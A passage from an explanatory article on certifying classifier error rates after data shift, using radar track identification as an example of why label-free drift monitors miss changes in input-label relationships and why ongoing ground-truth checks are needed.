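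After an alarm, engineers can use fresh labels to certify a new cut-off, but small samples give uneven results. Saeed and colleagues adapted their models to three new datasets and certified new cut-offs with 160 labelled cases for each, aiming for an error rate of at most 10 per cent. On a dataset of requests, many of which fitted no listed topic, the smaller model answered 44.5 per cent and was wrong on 4.5 per cent of those. On financial tweets it answered only 1.2 per cent, and 40 per cent of those answers were wrong. On the original data its error rate was 11.6 per cent, also over the limit.

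### What unlabelled data cannot reveal

Some changes cannot be detected from unlabelled data. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 tracks are low and fast, and 90 of those are hostile. The enemy then abandons this profile, and friendly pilots adopt it to avoid missiles. There are still 100 low, fast tracks in every 1,000, but now only 10 are hostile. If the sensor readings have not changed, the classifier gives the same scores and declares the same tracks hostile, and a drift alarm that uses only those readings does not go off.

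*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes this as a mathematical limit, not an engineering shortcoming. In its tests, changing only the link between inputs and outcomes did not change any of its monitoring measures in any time window. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that collecting more unlabelled tracks doesn't help, because they describe the inputs more precisely but don't show which labels produced them.

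Measuring errors therefore requires someone to keep finding out what the objects were. For friendly aircraft, staff can match radar tracks to flight records after each mission. Coalition aircraft flew about 1,370 sorties a day in Iraq in 2003, so if each had supplied one independent track, a little over two days of flying would have yielded the 2,995 needed for a 1 in 1,000 limit. Staff would have to check every friendly flight or a random sample of them. Checking only the tracks that had worried a crew would make the error rate look too high. Aircraft with failed transponders are hard to match, but leaving them out for that reason would make the rate look too low.
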